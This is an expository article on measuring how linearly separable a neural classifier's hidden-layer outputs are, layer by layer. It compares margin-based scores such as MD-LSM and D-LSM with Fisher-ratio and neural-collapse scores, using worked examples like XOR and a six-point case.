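# Linear separability of hidden-layer outputs as a layer-by-layer diagnostic of deep classifiers

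## What does it mean for a layer's outputs to be linearly separable?

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as images, into classes by passing them through a chain of layers. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, the chain is a composition of functions, f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))). The last function is the output layer and the earlier ones are the hidden layers. A typical hidden layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector (an affine map), then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to each coordinate. A common activation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest sum.

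That last decision is linear, so it can only separate classes with flat boundaries. No flat boundary separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs when they are represented as lists of pixel values, so the hidden layers have to transform them until one nearly does. To study this, researchers feed labelled inputs through the network and record the vector that a chosen layer produces for each one. These vectors are the hidden-layer outputs. Since about 2010, researchers have published a small number of papers on how close the classes are to linearly separable at each layer and training epoch.

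### From a yes-or-no property to a degree

A hyperplane is the set of points x that satisfy w·x + b = 0, for some nonzero vector w and some number b. In the plane it is a line. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has them entirely on opposite sides. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes that contain them) do not touch. The margin of a separating hyperplane is its distance to the nearest point of either set, and the largest possible margin is half the distance between the two hulls.

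Real hidden-layer outputs often fail the test because of a few stray points, and a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish these nearly separable cases from heavily mixed ones. The simplest measure of how close the outputs come is the best linear accuracy, the largest share of points that any single hyperplane puts on the correct side. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, note that this equals the share of points in the largest linearly separable subset. It reaches 1 exactly when the two classes are linearly separable. It never falls below the share of the larger class, since a hyperplane far from all the points can assign everything to that class. With 95 points of one class and 5 of the other, a best linear accuracy of 0.95 is therefore the lowest possible value and is no evidence of separation.

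Checking whether two finite sets are linearly separable is easy with a linear programme. When they are not, finding the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This is one reason researchers have proposed so many substitute scores.

With more than two classes, most authors use one-vs-rest, which requires each class to be linearly separable from all the others combined. This condition is stricter than the output layer needs. For example, if three classes lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, no single cut separates the middle class from the other two. But of the linear functions 0.5 − x, 0 and x − 1.5, the first is largest at 0, the second at 1 and the third at 2, so an output layer that computes all three and picks the largest classifies every point correctly.

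### The XOR example

The smallest standard example of a problem that is not linearly separable is XOR, or "exclusive or", in which the label is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Class 0 contains the points (0,0) and (1,1), and class 1 contains (0,1) and (1,0). The convex hulls of the two classes are the diagonals of a square, which cross at the centre, so no line separates the classes. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1/2 classifies every point correctly except (1,1), so the best linear accuracy is 3/4.

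One hidden layer with two ReLU units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), solves the problem. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, traces this solution to the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville.

| Input | Class | After the affine map | After ReLU | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,−1) | (0,0) | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | (2,1) | (2,1) | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |
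| (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |

The hyperplane h₁ − 2h₂ = 1/2 now separates class 0 from class 1 with a margin of 1/(2√5), about 0.22, the largest possible.

The affine map alone places all four points on one straight line, with class 1 in the middle and a point of class 0 at each end, so the best linear accuracy is still 3/4. ReLU then changes a single number in the table, from −1 to 0. This moves one class 0 point off the line, and a linear boundary can now separate the two classes.

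### Why the activation does the work

As in the table, no affine map can make linearly inseparable classes separable. Let T(x) = Mx + b be any affine map, and suppose that a hyperplane separates the classes after the map, so that v·T(x) + c is positive on one class and negative on the other. Substituting for T(x) gives (Mᵀv)·x + (v·b + c), an affine function of the original points with the same signs, so the classes were already separable before the map.

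Whether an affine map can destroy linear separability depends on its rank. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that injective maps, which never send two different vectors to the same point, preserve it. An affine map with matrix M is injective when the rank of M equals the input dimension. Every vector w in the input space can then be written as Mᵀv for some v, so every hyperplane in the input space has a counterpart in the output space that divides the points the same way. The best linear accuracy is therefore also unchanged, but the margin can change. For example, multiplying every coordinate by ten multiplies the margin by ten without affecting which points can be separated.

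Wei and colleagues also checked the correspondence in a trained vision transformer, an image classifier whose blocks contain an affine expansion followed by an activation. They mapped boundaries found on one side of the expansion to the other side. In 7.2 billion comparisons of a sample with a boundary, the two sides gave different results 84 times. In exact arithmetic there would be no differences, because every expansion they examined had full rank.

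A linear map whose rank is lower than its input dimension can destroy linear separability. Suppose class A consists of the points (0,0) and (1,0), and class B consists of (0,1) and (1,1). The line x₂ = 1/2 separates them. The map that keeps x₁ and drops x₂ sends both classes to the same two positions, 0 and 1, so the best linear accuracy falls from 1 to 1/2.

This small case contradicts Zhang and colleagues' theorem that linear transformations leave their separability measures unchanged. A hyperplane in the layer's output space corresponds to a hyperplane in the input space whose normal vector is a linear combination of the layer's weight vectors. The proof wrongly replaces a search over these combinations with a search over all vectors. The two searches are equivalent only when the weight vectors span the input space, which is impossible if the layer has fewer units than inputs. Separable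 classes remain separable after such a layer only if the normal vector of some separating hyperplane lies in the span of the weight vectors.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that hidden layers need nonlinear activations. This conclusion still holds, because it requires only that affine maps cannot create separability. The same reasoning applies to the other parts of practical networks, such as pooling and attention, where any gain in separability must also come from a nonlinear step. A nonlinear step does not guarantee a gain, however. ReLU maps both −1 and −2 to zero, so it erases the distinction between them even if they belong to different classes.

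### Less information, better classification

Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, applies to such chains. It states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then the mutual information between X and Z is at most that between X and Y. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In a classifier, the inequality implies that no hidden layer holds more information about the input, or about the label, than the layer before it. Yet linear classifiers usually do better on deeper layers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, remark that this looks at first like a contradiction. To show that the form of information matters as well as the amount, they compare a photograph of a lion with the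 same image file written out as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person who had to react to the lion could use only the photograph.

The inequality limits how much information is present but doesn't address how hard it is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this difficulty by defining information relative to a family V of predictors that a reader may use. The V-information from X to the label is the smallest average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) that any predictor in V achieves without seeing X, minus the smallest that any achieves when it sees X. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, processing X can increase V-information, as decryption does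 for a reader who cannot break ciphers. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, notes that a feature map creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

XOR shows all of these quantities moving at once. Let the four inputs be equally likely.

| | Raw input | After the ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the input | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
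| Information about the label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Label information usable by a linear classifier | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The hidden layer loses half a bit of information about the input because it merges (0,1) with (1,0), but it loses none about the label, which is the same for both points. On the raw points, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities gets its lowest average log loss by assigning probability 1/2 to every point, so the inputs don't help it. After the hidden layer, the same kind of classifier can bring its loss as close to zero as desired. The table lists zero for the raw points even though the best linear accuracy on them is 3/4, because a line that classifies three points correctly reduces the log loss on those three by less than it increases the loss on the fourth. Two reasonable measures of linear separability can therefore disagree even on four points.

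Hidden-layer outputs can become more linearly separable with depth even when the network discards no detail of its input. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that discards nothing before its final projection onto the classes. Every earlier step has an exact inverse, and they could recover ImageNet photographs from the last invertible layer with a relative error of about three parts in a million. The network misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet validation images, against 24.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network of similar size. At each depth, they then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a large margin, on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Its accuracy rose progressively with depth and jumped over the last three layers, ending slightly above the network's own 77%.

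Separability can therefore grow without a loss of information. The size of the increase is harder to interpret. Jacobsen and colleagues averaged each layer's outputs over image positions before training a support vector machine on them, and this averaging does discard information. Deeper layers also have fewer image positions and more channels, so their averaged vectors have more dimensions, which by itself makes separation easier.

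### Linear probes and the origin of the method

The classifiers in that experiment are linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the outputs of a frozen layer. A probe's error serves as a measurement of that layer. In Alain and Bengio's version, the probe at layer k turns the layer's output h into class probabilities, softmax(Wh + b), and training adjusts only W and b. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local optima. But training minimises log loss rather than maximising accuracy, so the probe can be less accurate than the best linear classifier, even on its own training points. On XOR, for example, a fully trained probe assigns each class probability 1/2 at every point.

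Researchers were fitting a simple model to every layer in turn before the practice had its name. *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (Montavon, Müller and Braun, 2010) introduced a version of it, and *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (Montavon, Braun and Müller, 2011) extended that version to more datasets and larger networks. The method first computes the similarity between each pair of a layer's outputs with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. It then extracts the d leading principal components from the matrix of similarities. These are the directions along which the points vary most in the space that the kernel defines. A linear or logistic model is fitted to these components rather than to the layer's own coordinates. Each layer then has a curve e(d), the error as a function of the number of components.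 A layer is good if its curve falls early, because a simple model then suffices.

The number of components, d, matters because a Gaussian kernel with enough components can separate any set of distinct points. On the raw XOR points, the first component is constant, the next two encode position along the sides or diagonals of the square, and the fourth is the XOR pattern itself. A model that uses only the first three can do no better than guessing. After the ReLU layer, with σ = 1, a threshold on the first component alone separates the classes.

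Montavon and colleagues used these curves and found support for two hypotheses, that deeper layers yield simpler and more accurate representations of the task and that a network's structure controls how fast those representations improve. The 2010 paper also reported that the best representations arose in networks that "discriminate" between classes only in their last layers.

Alain and Bengio acknowledge the shared starting point. They dropped the kernel and used the layer's coordinates directly, as the next layer and the output layer do. They also applied the method to far larger networks, including ResNet-50, where probe error fell almost steadily with depth. The method still requires training a separate probe for each layer in every snapshot of the network. Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure fast enough to compute at each layer after each training iteration, insensitive to outliers,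 and simple enough in form to prove theorems about.

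## How do margin-based scores measure separability?

A margin-based score depends on which side of a hyperplane the points fall, and often on how far from it they lie. Six points on a line are enough to compare the main scores. Class A contains 8, 20 and 35, and class B contains 0, 1 and 10. Class B's 10 lies between class A's 8 and 20, so no cut separates the classes, and the best linear accuracy is 5/6. A direction on a line can only point left or right, so readers can check each score by hand.

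### The slack of a support vector machine

A linear support vector machine gives each point the number f(x) = w·x + b and aims for f(x) ≥ 1 on class A and f(x) ≤ −1 on class B. The hard-margin version insists on this for every point, so it has no solution when the classes are not linearly separable. The soft-margin version lets points fall short at a price. The shortfall, or slack, is 1 − f(x) for a point of class A and 1 + f(x) for a point of class B, with negative values counted as zero. A slack above 1 means that the point is on the wrong side of the boundary. A smaller positive slack means that it is too close. Training minimises

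½‖w‖² + C × (total slack),

where the constant C sets the price. The total slack at the minimum is a separability score, and lower values mean better separation.

For the six points, the function with the least total slack is f(x) = (2x − 21)/19. The point 8 has slack 24/19, the point 10 has slack 18/19, and the others have none, so the total is 42/19, or about 2.21. The minimum for two classes of three points cannot exceed 6, because the constant function f(x) = 1 gives each point in class B a slack of 2 and each point in class A none.

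That calculation leaves out the term ½‖w‖². Without it, the smallest total slack is zero exactly when the classes are linearly separable. Including the term makes the score also depend on the scale of the data. Suppose each class has a single point, one at 0.1 and the other at 0, and C = 1. The classes are separable, but minimizing the full objective leaves a total slack of 1.99 out of a possible 2, because a steeper function would increase ½‖w‖² by more than it would reduce the slack. If both coordinates are 100 times larger, the slack falls to zero. Layers of a network differ in scale, so the total slack at a fixed C is not comparable between them unless the researcher rescales the outputs first.

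Computing time is a further obstacle. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, measured how long an exact yes-or-no test takes on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of digits. The test is a linear programme that searches for any w and b that satisfy the hard-margin conditions. Hajnal preferred it to standard support vector machine software because when a solver stops with a few errors left, a better hyperplane may still exist. The perceptron, an older algorithm that corrects one misclassified point at a time, has a similar weakness, since it finds a separating hyperplane in finitely many steps if one exists but otherwise runs forever.

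On a 2 GHz server processor, testing whether two digits from the training set were linearly separable took 6 to 25 seconds. Testing one digit against the other nine took 89 to 209 seconds. Seven of the 45 pairs were not separable, and no digit was separable from all the rest. At the same speed, one-vs-rest tests for ten classes, at ten layers, after each of 100 epochs, would take 10 to 24 days. Training a soft-margin machine means solving a quadratic programme with a similar set of constraints and an extra variable for each image, so it is unlikely to be much faster.

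A graded score that takes less computation than the exact test may disagree with it. Hajnal compared the exact test's results with a "degree" of linear separability that Zhong and colleagues had earlier calculated for all 45 pairs of digits. The six pairs with the lowest degree were not separable, but 5 and 6, which are separable, had a slightly lower degree than 2 and 3, which are not.

### From two sets of points to one set of differences

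Zhang and colleagues' measures, the MD-LSMs, replace the two classes with their Minkowski difference. This is the collection of all vectors m = a − b, with a from class A and b from class B. If the classes have I and J points, there are I × J differences. For the six points there are nine:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8 | 8 | 7 | −2 |
| a = 20 | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| a = 35 | 35 | 34 | 25 |

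Zhang and colleagues prove that two classes are linearly separable exactly when all the differences a − b, with a from one class and b from the other, lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. If a hyperplane with normal vector ω separates the classes, then ω·a > ω·b for every pair, so ω·(a − b) > 0. Conversely, if ω·(a − b) > 0 for every pair, then the smallest ω·a is greater than the largest ω·b, and the hyperplane on which ω·x is halfway between those two values separates the classes. In the example, the single negative entry, 8 − 10 = −2, prevents separation.

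Taking the difference between every pair of points from opposite classes removes the offset b from the problem, since a hyperplane through the origin is defined by its direction alone. When the classes are separable, the distance from the origin to the convex hull of these differences is twice the largest possible margin. The drawback is the number of points, as two classes of 1,000 images together produce a million differences.

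### Four scores from the same differences

When the classes are not separable, every hyperplane through the origin has some differences on its wrong side. The four MD-LSMs count or weigh these differences in different ways. Each is the maximum of the formula below over all directions ω. The sums run over all differences, and sgn is +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero.

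| Score | Formula for one direction ω | Value for the six points |
|---|---|---|
| LS* | share of differences with ω·m > 0 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 |
| LS0 | Σ sgn(ω·m) / IJ | (8 − 1)/9 = 7/9 ≈ 0.778 |
| LS1 | \|Σ ω·m\| / Σ \|ω·m\| | 156/160 = 0.975 |
| LS2 | (Σ ω·m)² / Σ (ω·m)² | 156²/3984 ≈ 6.11 |

Apart from ties, LS* is the largest area under the ROC curve that any linear score can reach. A ROC curve plots, for every threshold on a numerical score, the share of class A above the threshold against the share of class B above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a random point of A has a higher score than a random point of B. Reversing ω turns wrongly ordered pairs into correctly ordered ones, so without ties LS* is never below 1/2, whatever the class sizes. The lowest possible value of the best linear accuracy, however, rises with the share of the larger class.

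LS0 equals 2LS* − 1 when no difference lies on the hyperplane, so it usually gives the same information as LS* on a scale that starts at 0. For the raw XOR points, LS0 is 0 because the four differences form two opposite pairs.

LS1 weights each difference by its distance from the hyperplane. It is higher than LS* in the example because the one negative difference is also the smallest in magnitude. This weighting creates a problem in ReLU layers, which output many exact zeros. Suppose one unit outputs 3 for a single photograph in class A and 0 for every other photograph in both classes. Along that unit's axis, no difference is negative, so the numerator of LS1 equals the denominator and the score is 1. Yet if class A has 1,000 photographs, only one difference in a thousand is positive. An LS1 of 1 therefore doesn't prove that the classes are separable, whereas an LS* or LS0 of 1 does.

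Zhang and colleagues describe LS2, which uses squares, as having no upper limit, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to the number of pairs. Dividing by that number gives a score between 0 and 1, which is 6.11/9 ≈ 0.679 for the six points. The normalised score reaches 1 only if all differences have the same projection on ω, so all points in a class must have the same value along that direction. This is a much stronger condition than separability. For example, the classes {1, 100} and {0} are separable, but their normalised LS2 is only 0.51, lower than that of the six inseparable points.

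Even so, normalised LS2 is a lower bound on LS*. We can choose the sign of ω so that the sum of the projections is positive. Leaving out the negative projections can only increase this sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of the positive projections is at most the number of positive projections times the sum of all squared projections. Dividing by the sum of squares and by the number of pairs shows that LS* is at least as large as normalised LS2. In the example, LS* is 0.889 and normalised LS2 is 0.679.

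For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues score each class against all the others and average the results, weighted by class size. This average is as strict as one-vs-rest separability, so it can fall below 1 even when an output layer can classify every point correctly. For example, when three classes lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the outer classes have LS* = 1 and the middle class has LS* = 1/2, so the multiclass score is 5/6.

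### How LS* relates to accuracy

Theorem 7 in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 preprint links LS* to the largest linearly separable subset of the points. Let p be the share of class A that belongs to this subset, and q the share of class B. The theorem includes two inequalities:

1. The best linear accuracy is at least LS*.
2. LS* is at least as large as both p and q.

The six points are a counterexample to both claims. A threshold between 1 and 8 misclassifies only the point 10, so p = 1, q = 2/3 and the best accuracy is 5/6. LS* is 8/9, which is between 5/6 and 1.

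The inequalities are also hard to reconcile with each other. Best accuracy is an average of p and q, weighted by class size, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Together, the inequalities would force LS*, the best accuracy, p and q to be equal for every pair of classes. XOR is a counterexample because its best accuracy is 3/4, with all of one class and half of the other classified correctly.

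Both errors come from the pairs that involve a discarded point. The proof of the first inequality sets LS* equal to p × q, which is 2/3 in the example. That counts only the six pairs with no discarded point. But the discarded point 10 lies to the left of 20 and 35, so two more pairs are in the right order. The proof of the second inequality bounds the number of wrongly ordered pairs by the number of pairs with a discarded point of A or the number with a discarded point of B, whichever is smaller. The first number is zero here, yet one pair is in the wrong order. A wrongly ordered pair may contain a discarded point from either class, so the bound must include both counts.

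After this correction, the argument proves that LS* is at least p × q. For two classes of equal size with best accuracy α, a pair of limits follows:

2α − 1 ≤ LS* ≤ 1 − 2(1 − α)².

The lower limit holds because p + q = 2α, and pq is smallest when p or q is 1. The upper limit holds because, for any cut along any direction, the share of A above the cut can exceed the share of B above it by at most 2α − 1. Otherwise, the cut would have an accuracy above α. The ROC curve therefore stays at or below a straight line, and the area under that line, capped at height 1, is 1 − 2(1 − α)². With α = 5/6, LS* must lie between 2/3 and 17/18. Accuracy can therefore rise while LS* falls, or fall while LS* rises, as long as both stay within these limits.

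Zhang and colleagues published a journal version, *MD-LSM*, in Neural Networks in 2026. The counterexample applies to that version only if the theorem has the same form there.

### The mean-difference shortcut

The four scores differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. LS* and LS0 count signs, and a count changes in jumps as the hyperplane turns, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. Finding the best LS* is NP-hard when the dimension can grow, because the densest-hemisphere problem is a special case. If class B is the single point 0, the differences are the points of class A, which can be any points, and the task is to find the half-space through the origin that contains the most of them. LS0 has the same difficulty.

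LS1 is easier to compute. Multiplying ω by a constant doesn't change the score, so one can fix the sum of the projections at 1 and minimise the sum of their absolute values. This is a linear programme, though it has one absolute value for every pair. LS2 has a closed form. If M is the matrix whose columns are the differences and s is the sum of those columns, the best direction is (MMᵀ)⁻¹s and the score is sᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹s, with a pseudo-inverse if MMᵀ is singular. Both MMᵀ and s can be computed from sums over each class, without listing all the pairs.

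The matrix MMᵀ can still be very large. A convolutional layer with 16 channels of 32 × 32 positions outputs 16,384 numbers per image, so the matrix has about 268 million entries. Zhang and colleagues found the exact calculation too slow to repeat after each epoch, so in their experiments they evaluated all four scores along the mean-difference direction, which points from one class mean to the other. This amounts to replacing MMᵀ with the identity matrix, as if the differences had the same spread in every direction.

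In the hidden layer of the XOR network, the classes are linearly separable, but projecting them onto the mean-difference direction does not separate them. Class 0 lies at (0,0) and (2,1), and both points of class 1 lie at (1,0). The class means are (1, 1/2) and (1, 0), so the mean-difference direction is vertical. Along it, the points of class 1 coincide with the class 0 point at (0,0).

| Direction | Projected differences | Normalised LS2 | Share of differences above 0 |
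|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (0,−1) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best, (1,−2) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden layer makes the classes perfectly separable, but the shortcut gives it only half the maximum score. LS1 is 1 along both directions because it does not count the two ties. The class means of the raw XOR points coincide, so those points have no mean-difference direction.

The shortcut's scores can also change under coordinate changes that don't affect separability. For example, replacing the hidden coordinates (h₁, h₂) with (h₁ − 2h₂, h₁) is an invertible linear map, so the exact scores stay the same. But the class means now differ only in the new first coordinate, which is the best direction, and the shortcut's normalised LS2 rises from 0.5 to 1. A curve drawn with the shortcut can therefore rise or fall at a purely linear step.

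The curves Zhang and colleagues measured depend heavily on this choice of direction. For their smaller networks they used 2,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, each made of 3,072 numbers. If no image is an exact weighted combination of the others, with weights that add up to 1, some hyperplane separates the 2,000 points under any labelling. Real images come close enough to this condition that Hajnal found all 45 digit pairs in the MNIST test set separable, with about 2,000 images per pair and only 784 pixels each. The exact LS*, LS0 and LS1 of the aeroplane and car images are therefore almost certainly 1 before the first layer, so no hidden layer could raise them. Zhang and colleagues still usually found higher values in hidden layers than in the original data. These higher values reflect greater separation along the line between the class means, which is closer to what the discriminant-based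 scores measure.

### Keeping one class whole

MD-LSM treats the two classes alike. D-LSM, the directional measure of Wei and colleagues, instead requires a hyperplane to keep every point of one class, the target, on its side. It then counts how many points of the other class must come along. Let m be the smallest number of points of B in any half-space that contains all of A, where a half-space is one side of a hyperplane together with the hyperplane itself. The score is

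s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|,

where |A| is the number of points in A. It equals 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable. The search can skip most half-spaces, because one can always slide the boundary towards the target class until it touches the class's convex hull, and this never lets in another point of B.

For the six points, the smallest half-line that extends right and contains all of A starts at 8. It also contains the B point at 10, so s(A, B) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The smallest half-line that extends left and contains all of B starts at 10. It also contains the A point at 8, so s(B, A) is 2/3 as well.

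The two directions can give very different values. Put two points of class A at −1 and 1 and ten points of class B between them. Any half-line that contains both points of A also contains all of B, so s(A, B) = 1 − 10/2 = −4. A half-line that contains all of B needs to include only one point of A, so s(B, A) = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A negative score means that the unavoidable intruders outnumber the target class. Scores can fall far below zero in one-vs-rest problems. With 200 classes of 500 images each, the lowest possible score is 1 − 99,500/500 = −198.

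Wei and colleagues divide by the size of the target class because one intruder matters less beside 10,000 target points than beside 100. But the score then depends on how many points the researcher samples from each class. In the six-point example, listing each point of A twice raises s(A, B) from 2/3 to 5/6, although no point has moved.

D-LSM never exceeds the best linear accuracy. The half-space used to compute the score misclassifies m of the |A| + |B| points, so its accuracy is 1 − m/(|A| + |B|), which is at least 1 − m/|A|. The two are equal only when m = 0. D-LSM depends on a single point of the ROC curve, where all of A is above the threshold and the share of B above it is lowest, while LS* depends on the whole curve.

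This makes D-LSM sensitive to a single stray target point. The table shows the effect of moving one of the six points. The best accuracy is 5/6 in every row.

| Class A (class B is 0, 1, 10) | LS* | LS1 | Normalised LS2 | s(A, B) | s(B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 20, 35 | 0.889 | 0.975 | 0.679 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 8, 20, 350 | 0.889 | 0.996 | 0.373 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| −5, 20, 35 | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.366 | 0 | 0.667 |

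Moving a correctly placed point further away leaves LS* and D-LSM unchanged, but raises LS1 and nearly halves LS2. Moving the point at 8 to −5 puts it beyond all of class B, so every half-line that contains A now contains all of B, and s(A, B) falls to 0. The reverse score doesn't change, since any half-line that contains B must still contain one point of A. Of the four MD-LSMs, only LS* and LS0 are unaffected by how far away an outlier lies.

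In two dimensions, Wei and colleagues compute D-LSM exactly. They take every line that joins a corner of the target class's convex hull to a point of the other class, and record its perpendicular direction. The number of intruders can change only at these directions, so testing each one and a direction between each neighbouring pair is enough. In higher dimensions, an exact answer requires either a combinatorial search with many linear programmes or a mixed-integer programme, and both become impractical for the outputs of a modern network.

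For such outputs, Wei and colleagues train a linear function f with two losses. The target loss penalises target points on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second loss penalises points of the other class on the target side. Training starts with the target loss alone. After each pass through the data, the procedure checks whether every target point is on the correct side. If any is not, it increases the weight of the target loss and switches the second loss off for the next pass. If all are, it switches the second loss on and counts the points of the other class on the target side. The final estimate uses the boundary with the fewest such points among those that kept every target point on the correct side. A single linear layer with one output per class runs all the one-vs-rest searches at once.

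Every boundary counted in the estimate is also a candidate for the exact score, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. An estimate of 1 therefore proves that the classes are linearly separable, but a lower estimate could mean that they overlap or that the search missed a better boundary. This complicates comparisons between layers, because separate searches before and after an affine map that never merges points can return different estimates, even though such a map cannot change the true D-LSM. In their study of a transformer, Wei and colleagues therefore used the larger of the two estimates for both sides of the map.

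## How do discriminant-based scores measure it, and do the two families agree?

Discriminant-based scores compare the distance between class means with the spread of the points around those means. Most of them need little computation because they don't search for the hyperplane with the fewest errors. The six points from the previous section can serve as a test case again. Class A contains 8, 20 and 35, and class B contains 0, 1 and 10.

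### Scatter and the Fisher ratio

Along a single direction, the Fisher ratio of two classes is

F = (mean of A − mean of B)² / (variance of A + variance of B).

Class A has mean 21 and variance 122. Class B has mean 11/3 and variance 182/9, or about 20.2. The squared distance between the means is about 300.4, and the variances sum to about 142.2, so F = 300.4/142.2, or about 2.11. A higher F means better separation.

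The distance between means is a poor measure of separability without the spread. *Power law scaling for classification accuracy in physical neural networks* (2026) illustrates this by applying a multiclass relative of F to two groups of clusters. The group with the larger distances between means has far more scattered points, so it scores 1.4 while the other scores 4.8.

In several dimensions, each direction has its own F, and two scatter matrices hold the information for all directions at once. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, define them as

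SS_w = (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)(xₖᵢ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ (within classes),

SS_b = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (x̄ₖ − x̄)(x̄ₖ − x̄)ᵀ (between classes).

Here xₖᵢ is point i of class k, nₖ is the size of the class, x̄ₖ is its mean, and x̄ is the mean of all n points. The six points lie on a line, so both matrices are single numbers, 71.1 and 75.1, which add up to the total variance, 146.2.

For two classes with covariance matrices C_A and C_B and mean difference δ, F is highest along the direction (C_A + C_B)⁻¹δ, where it equals δᵀ(C_A + C_B)⁻¹δ. Multiplying δ by the inverse matrix turns it away from coordinates in which the classes spread widely. In the hidden layer of the XOR network, F is 1 along the mean-difference direction but infinite along (1,−2), because each class projects to a single value there and so has zero variance.

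### Separation fuzziness and its relatives

He and Su combine the two matrices into separation fuzziness:

fuzziness = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺).

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse. SS_b has no ordinary inverse here because K class means differ in at most K − 1 directions, usually far fewer than the layer's dimensions. The pseudo-inverse inverts SS_b in the directions where the means differ and gives zero in all others. Low fuzziness means good separation. The six points have a fuzziness of 71.1/75.1, or about 0.947.

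With two classes, the means differ in a single direction, so fuzziness takes account of spread only along that direction. If the classes are the same size, SS_w in that direction is half the sum of the two class variances, and SS_b is a quarter of the squared distance between the means. Fuzziness is therefore 2/F, where F is computed along the same direction.

Some researchers avoid the pseudo-inverse by dividing one trace by the other. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which studies neural networks that make predictions from tables of data, computes Tr(SS_b)/Tr(SS_w) at each layer. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses the inverse ratio to measure how far each class has shrunk towards its mean in the last hidden layer, and calls it NC1. But *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) defines NC1 as fuzziness divided by the number of classes. In the XOR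 network's hidden layer, the 2026 NC1 is 10 and the 2022 NC1 is 1.

The two versions differ because the traces include within-class spread in directions where the class means don't differ. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) measured this part of the spread separately in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. It kept growing, while the spread in directions where the means do differ fell steadily.

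Xu and Liu also show that an invertible linear map can change fuzziness. In their example, the class means differ only in the first coordinate, and the within-class spread is the same in every direction. Replacing (x, y) with (x + y, y) raises fuzziness from 1 to 2, because it adds the spread of the second coordinate to the first. Replacing (x, y) with (x + ty, y) raises it to 1 + t², which grows without bound as |t| increases. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model* derives that a linear layer leaves NC1 approximately unchanged, but the derivation assumes a pseudo-inverse approximation that fails badly in this example.

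A third difficulty is numerical. In Xu and Liu's ResNet-50, the 999th eigenvalue of the between-class matrix was only about 0.002. The pseudo-inverse turns such small eigenvalues into large ones, so the score depends on the threshold below which the software treats an eigenvalue as zero. They propose a replacement, the variability collapse index:

VCI = 1 − Tr(SS_T⁺ SS_b)/rank(SS_b), where SS_T = SS_w + SS_b.

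VCI does not change under invertible linear maps. It determines the smallest squared error a linear classifier can achieve with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For two classes of equal size, VCI equals 2/(2 + F), where F is taken along the direction that maximizes it. For the six points, VCI is 0.486.

### LS2 is a Fisher ratio on another scale

Zhang and colleagues' normalised LS2 is the squared average of the projected differences a − b over the average of their squares.

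The average difference is the distance between the two projected means, Δ. Since every point of A occurs with every point of B, the variance of the differences is the sum of the class variances, V_A + V_B. The average squared difference is this variance plus Δ². Therefore

normalised LS2 = Δ²/(V_A + V_B + Δ²) = F/(1 + F).

For the six points, this gives 2.11/3.11, or 0.679, the value found earlier from the nine differences.

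F/(1 + F) rises whenever F rises, so the same direction maximises both scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite. They observe that the matrix in the denominator of LS2, MMᵀ, differs from the within-class matrix in their version of Fisher's score, and infer that the two scores choose different hyperplanes. The matrices do differ, but for two classes of n points each,

MMᵀ = n(A_cA_cᵀ + B_cB_cᵀ) + n²δδᵀ,

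where the columns of A_c and B_c are the deviations of the points from their class means. The last term is a multiple of the matrix in the numerator. Adding it to the denominator changes the value of the score but not the direction that maximises it. On the six points, the two terms are 1,280 and 2,704, and their sum is 3,984, the denominator of LS2.

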